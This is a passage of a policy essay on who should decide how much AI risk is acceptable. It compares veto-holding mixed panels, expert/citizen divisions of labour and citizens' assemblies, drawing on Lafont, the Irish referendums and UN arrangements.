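Giving each group a veto may be good when a company is asking permission to release a dangerous system. But if the proposal is a new safety rule, industry alone could block it, which would protect the system. A veto favours whatever happens when the groups don't agree, so the choice of that default matters more than which groups are included.

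Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit it is unclear how to identify community representatives and make them legitimate. Campaign groups that speak for "affected communities" have often appointed themselves, whereas a lottery gives every resident the same chance of a seat.

Votes on mixed panels also make it hard to tell members' estimates of risk from their values. Suppose two members vote on whether a new system is safe enough to release. An engineer thinks the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, would tolerate one in 100, and votes yes. A nurse thinks it is one in a million, would tolerate only one in ten million, and votes no. The nurse believes the system is 1,000 times safer than the engineer does, but anyone who saw only the votes would probably assume that the engineer thought it safer. If new evidence showed that the engineer's estimate was right, neither vote would change.

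Bodies with mixed membership work better when the members write down what they disagree about. Their discussions are useful even if there is no benefit in having them all vote. For example, a nurse can ask whether a safety test resembles a real hospital, and an engineer who has never worked in one may learn from the question.

### Dividing the question

In a third design, experts estimate the risk, and citizens or elected officials decide how much of it to accept. Governments have done roughly this on climate change and nuclear power. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the President appoints and the Senate confirms, decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living near a reactor already faced. Engineers could then calculate whether a reactor met that goal.

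The division is never complete. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because they must decide when evidence is strong enough to accept a claim, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject claims, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do.

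Jeffrey's reply works well for reactors, where engineers have failure rates for pumps and valves. For AI, the probability itself is in dispute. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. If an assembly accepted a risk of at most 0.1%, AI would be over the limit by both estimates. If it accepted up to 1%, AI would be over the limit only by the experts' estimate. Whoever sets the limit therefore also has to decide what happens when experts disagree, and should settle both in advance, much as Kent advised for collider experiments.

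The UN has built only the first half of this design. Its scientists can assess the risk, but no one at the UN has the job of saying how much risk is acceptable.

### Whether citizens' assemblies bypass the public

If citizens are to set the limit, a citizens' assembly looks attractive, since its members have time to study the evidence and needn't win an election. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) to giving such assemblies the power to decide. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

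1. The members of an assembly resemble the public when they arrive, but hearing evidence and arguing about it changes their minds.
2. By the end they no longer think as the public thinks, so their verdict isn't the public's.
3. Everyone else would have to obey conclusions that nobody has persuaded them to accept. Lafont calls this blind deference.
4. Other citizens can't assume that they would have joined the assembly's majority. On a question of values, they might have agreed with its minority.

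Lafont would still use assemblies to challenge governments and start public arguments, but not to replace those arguments.

People already defer to parliaments, as defenders of these assemblies point out, but voters can remove a government they dislike. They can't remove an assembly that has already disbanded. Landemore stresses that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of taking part, though in a large country that chance would be tiny. If the United States chose a new assembly of 1,000 people every year from about 250 million adults, someone eligible for 60 years would have about one chance in 4,200 of ever serving.

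Small assemblies can also misrepresent even a perfectly informed public. If 55% of that public would accept a given risk, a random panel of 60 people would have about an 18% chance of producing a majority against it. With 1,000 members, the chance falls below one in 1,000.

A better reply to Lafont is to let the public have the last word. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended legalizing abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In March 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes on family and care that had also begun with an assembly's recommendations, although the government had altered the wording. That result gives Lafont some support, since an assembly's approval didn't guarantee the public's, but it also shows that the safeguard worked, because voters were able to block the changes.

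Another common objection is that lay members adopt the views of whoever briefs them. This is a real risk for AI, because many of the people best able to explain the newest systems work for the companies that sell them or for groups that campaign about their dangers. Danish consensus conferences, which began in 1987, reduced the problem by having lay panels write their own questions and help choose the experts who answered them. Opposing sides can also check the briefing papers before an assembly meets.

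Neither precaution proves that the members weren't swayed. A direct test would be to run two assemblies on the same question, with briefings from different teams, and compare the results. If one accepted a 1% risk and the other refused anything above 0.01%, the difference would probably be due mostly to the briefings. Politicians and expert panels would struggle with this test too, because lobbyists brief ministers every day and the UN's scientists depend on what developers choose to publish.

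Ireland's safeguard can't be used for a danger to the whole world, because there is no worldwide electorate to vote in a referendum. The nearest substitute is the UN General Assembly, where Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has one vote, the same as India with 1.4 billion, and where many governments never won a free election. In 2027 the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue are due to consult governments on shared priorities for governing AI, but their instructions don't mention agreeing on how much risk to accept.
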